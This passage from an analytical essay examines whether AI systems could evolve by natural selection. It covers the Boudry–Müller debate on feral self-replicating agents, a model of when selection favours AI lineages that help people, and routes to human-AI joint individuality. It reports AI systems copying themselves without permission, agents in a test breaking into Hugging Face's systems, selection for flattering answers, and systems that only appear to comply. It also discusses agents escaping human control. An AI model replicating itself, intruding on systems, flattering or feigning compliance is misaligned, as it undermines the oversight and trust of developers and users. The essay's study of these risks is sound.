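Boudry's closest comparison for feral AI is computer viruses. Hackers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades without a truly catastrophic result, which is some evidence that defenders can keep up. It is much weaker evidence that feral AI would not evolve, because most viruses don't vary, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge. Some viruses do alter their own code, but only because a hacker built them to, whereas a self-copying AI agent might rewrite itself in ways nobody planned.

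*PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's case as a commentary in July 2026, with a reply from his opponents. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes without explicit instructions or permission. They say this ability did not come from evolution but could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

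In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because the success of the deception doesn't affect whether the model is copied in future. This is too strong, because if flattering answers keep customers, the developer has a reason to run more copies of that model and to build the next one from it. People would still be doing the selecting, but they would be selecting for flattery without meaning to.

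The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both think uncontrolled Darwinian evolution of AI would be dangerous even if the systems were no cleverer than people, and that incomplete efforts to wipe them out would favour hardier variants. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thinks some will eventually escape human control, by accident or through malice. But he expects a long arms race, since parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Müller and his co-authors think the danger is closer and that regulators should act before it becomes obvious.

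### What AI systems copy and inherit now

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose to replace general impressions with a checklist. They would ask whether a system can start new copies of itself, whether changes to it last, what produces variation, what selects among the variants, and what the system can reach, such as web browsers or rented computers. In late 2026, the four questions about evolution itself have roughly these answers:

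| Question | AI systems in late 2026 | Who is mostly in control |
|---|---|---|
| What do the copies consist of? | Model weights and the software around them | Developers and users, though some systems have copied themselves |
| What varies? | Weights, prompts, stored memories, tools and code | Engineers, with more and more help from AI |
| What do later versions inherit? | Weights, data, methods and prompts, often from several earlier systems | Developers, though some agents keep and revise their own memories and tools |
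| What decides which versions spread? | Test scores, sales, cost and users' preferences | Developers, customers and platforms |

AI systems therefore meet Lewontin's conditions, but mostly through people's decisions. Variation and inheritance have moved furthest from direct human control, while people still decide most of the copying and selection. For example, Rana and Singh describe an agent that can revise its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

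*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions an OpenAI test in 2026 in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is serious evidence that agents can act against their developers' wishes. But an ecosystem scenario would also require that escaped agents keep making copies, that the copies inherit differences, and that those differences affect how many further copies they make. The experiments on self-copying bear more on the first of these requirements than on the other two.

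Researchers disagree about whether today's AI reproduces. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes it as "persistence without descent", because developers keep retraining and updating what is in effect one lasting system. On this view, a model that improves resembles Gaia, a single thing with a history. Lo and Zhao instead count each fixed amount of computing that runs a model as an individual. They count the amount of computing that carries over into the next round of training and use as its offspring, so there is a population to select from.

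### When selection could favour helping people

Lo and Zhao assume that lineages of AI systems compete, and ask when selection would favour those that help people. In their model, a selfish AI unit uses all its resources to make more units, while a helpful one uses a fraction *c* of its resources to provide a service to people. In each generation there is a chance *p* of a failure that hits every unit in the lineage, such as a fault in shared software. People then restore helpful units with probability *s* and selfish ones with probability 1 − *s*. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, and *h* is its capacity to do so divided by people's capacity.

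If people offer restoration but no other reward, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which the share of helpful units is

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1)

A negative result means that selection favours no help at all, and a result above 1 means that it favours constant help. The formula applies only if *s* is above one half. If people restore both kinds equally often, helping never pays. The table assumes a 2% chance of failure and a cost of 10%:

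| Chance that people restore a helpful unit (*s*) | AI's own capacity relative to people's (*h*) | Share of helpful units favoured |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | about 15% |
| 95% | 0.1 | about 4% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

In the first row, helping reduces the lineage's growth by 2% in a normal generation. After a failure, people restore the helpful fifth of its units, while a wholly selfish lineage dies out. As with the plants in good and bad years, avoiding one total loss outweighs slightly slower growth in each normal generation.

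Helping people gives a lineage an advantage only if people direct their own help to the systems that helped them. If people become healthier or richer and simply have more resources to spend on AI, selfish lineages also benefit, without having helped. If people also reward helpful units in normal times, and the extra reward is greater than what the units lose by helping, selection favours helping all the time.

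The advantage of helping people can disappear in several ways. A lineage may need fewer resources to restore itself than to rely on people. A growing AI population may spread people's limited capacity over so many units that each gets little. People may also stop checking which systems are helpful, since those who check do the work and others share the benefit. Penalties don't reliably solve the problem, because harsh penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply when people can't judge AI behaviour accurately. Even where selection favours some help, it may be too little to prevent the human population from declining.

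Lo and Zhao chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not measure them. The result also depends on units in a lineage acting independently. If all copies of a model made the same choice at the same time, a mixture would no longer protect the lineage, and selection would favour always helping or never helping. The part about people who stop checking is the least convincing as a forecast because it treats checking as an inherited trait, whereas a government can require the checks and make everyone share the burden. The point about dependence is stronger because, whatever the numbers, a system that can repair and copy itself has less to gain from pleasing people.

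### People and AI as one unit

Lo and Zhao treat people and AI as separate populations. Rainey, who also worked on the bacteria that evolved to switch forms, asks whether the two could come to reproduce as a single unit, a change biologists call a *major transition in individuality*. Such a transition produced the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy, which descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. AI would be an unusual case because people made it, but organisms have given rise to new lineages before. Some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils, for example, spread from animal to animal and evolve on their own.

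Rainey describes three routes:

- AI systems that don't reproduce become so important that people's success depends on working with them. This changes selection on people but does not by itself create a new unit.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve independently, then form a lasting partnership with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with other cells.
- Children receive AI systems derived from those their parents used. Each family's combination of people and AI then has its own line of descent, and selection can act on the combination.

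The third route requires only a dependable rule for passing AI on, and the AI doesn't have to enter anyone's genes. But it would be slow. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 generations of AI fit into one human generation, so a system passed from parent to child might soon lose most of what made it distinctive. Unless the family's own data and settings survived each update, selection would have hardly any inheritance to act on.

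Businesses could change faster, since they don't have to wait for children to grow up. They already vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that they could start to if an AI system held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods. Someone could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a similar company. Competition would then favour the combinations of system and staff that spread best, and these companies would tend to keep the employees who complied with the system's decisions.

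Rainey warns that people would not necessarily stay in charge of such a combination just because they had started it. The bacteria that became mitochondria lost most of their genes, and the cell's nucleus now controls them. His account is speculative, but the business version at least suggests two things to look for. Offshoots would have to resemble their parent company more than they resembled its competitors, and the differences they inherited would have to affect how many offshoots they produced.
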